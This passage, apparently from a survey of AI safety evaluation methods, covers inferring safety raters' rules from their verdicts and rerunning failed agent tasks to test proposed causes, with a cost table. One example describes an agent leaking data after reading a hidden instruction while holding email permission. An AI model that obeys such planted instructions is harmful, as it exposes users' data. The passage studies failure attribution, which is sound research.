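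Accurate prediction also doesn't show that a concept influenced the rater's verdict. To test this, GPT-4o edits an unsafe text to remove the concepts behind the prediction, and the rater judges it again. As in the tests that changed labels or apologies, a new verdict suggests that the removed concepts mattered. The rules and the raters agreed on most of the edited texts. But some edits merely added a disclaimer that the text was fictional, and the test covered only LLM raters.

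In another test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. Comparing the two inferred rules revealed this difference.

They then applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and compared each person's rule with one inferred from expert verdicts. Some people, who had probably misunderstood the task, flagged conversations because the user was hostile, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy didn't clearly allow or forbid.

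Differences between groups of raters may reflect their values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

These distinctions matter because raters who make mistakes need training, vague policies need rewriting, and differences in values require a decision about whose view should count. But the researchers have to draw them by interpreting the inferred rules. A rater who flags every conversation with a hostile user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot should end such conversations. The inferred rule would be the same in either case. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the method shows what raters disagree about, "but not why".

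### Rerunning a failure without its suspected cause

The most direct way to test a cause label is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the failure happens again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that several methods define a cause by this test but never run it. Instead, a judge reads the log and estimates what would have happened.

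Ma and colleagues test proposed causes of failure in teams of agents that search the web and answer questions. A model reads the log of a failed task, proposes a faulty step, and writes a correction, such as a clearer instruction. The system then restarts from its saved state at that step, with the correction applied. The researchers repeat this three times. Success in at least two runs supports the proposed cause. If the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little progress, that counts against the proposed cause.

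In one case, the model blamed an agent for failing to find a data file that the agent had already opened. The log made this explanation plausible, but rerunning the agent with an instruction to open the file again didn't help, which showed that the explanation was wrong.

However, many of these tests are inconclusive. On the easiest of three sets of tasks, the reruns supported 35% of the proposed causes, counted against 24% and were inconclusive for 29%, with partial support for the rest. On the set with the fewest clear results, 67% were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction, such as jumping to the bottom of a web page. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. The tests also covered failures to complete a task, not unsafe actions.

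A failure can also disappear by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which 6.9% of failures vanished on a plain rerun. At that rate, a useless correction would appear to work in at least two of three runs only about 1.4% of the time. If plain reruns succeeded 30% of the time, that figure would rise to about 22%, so testers need to rerun the failure without the correction as well and compare the success rates.

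A successful correction also doesn't show that the step was the only cause. Suppose an agent leaks data because it reads a hidden instruction and has permission to send email. Blocking either one prevents the leak, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found this kind of double counting in a simulation where the true causes were known.

The opposite problem arises when either cause alone is enough to make the reply unsafe, as with the clinic chatbot's leak and its dosing advice. If testers remove one at a time, the reply stays unsafe and they would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause, so they need to remove both together.

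Researchers can also add a fault to a run and replay it, so that they know the cause in advance. The dataset Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels made this way. Such data could help researchers estimate how often people or models mislabel causes, although deliberate faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Cost and coverage

The methods need different kinds of records, so few cases allow all of them.

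| Method | Main cost | What it needs | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better forms | A few more judgements per item | Raters willing to record doubts | Incidents and graded replies |
| Longer definitions | Repeated writing and checking | Someone to settle edge cases | Large numbers of similar items |
| Annotator Policy Models | Computing, with no extra rating | Many verdicts from each rater | Large grading projects |
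| Reruns | Several runs per suspected cause | Saved states and control runs | Tests of agents |

Reruns probably take the most work. On one set of tasks, Ma and colleagues tested 99 proposed causes for 25 failures three times each, for a total of 297 reruns. They also had to collect new failures because the published logs didn't contain enough information to restart the agents.

Incident coders working from news stories can usually improve only their forms and definitions. A company may be able to rerun its own system, but it can't recreate the events around it, such as those in the companion-chatbot case. Risk reports have a similar limit, since a developer can repeat a test but can't observe a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

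Improving the forms is the sensible first step because the other methods can use the same records. Original ratings show where a definition is unclear, and they supply the verdicts needed to infer each rater's rules. Engineers can use a list of possible causes to decide what to remove in a rerun. They can then limit reruns to failures where the repair depends on which cause is real.
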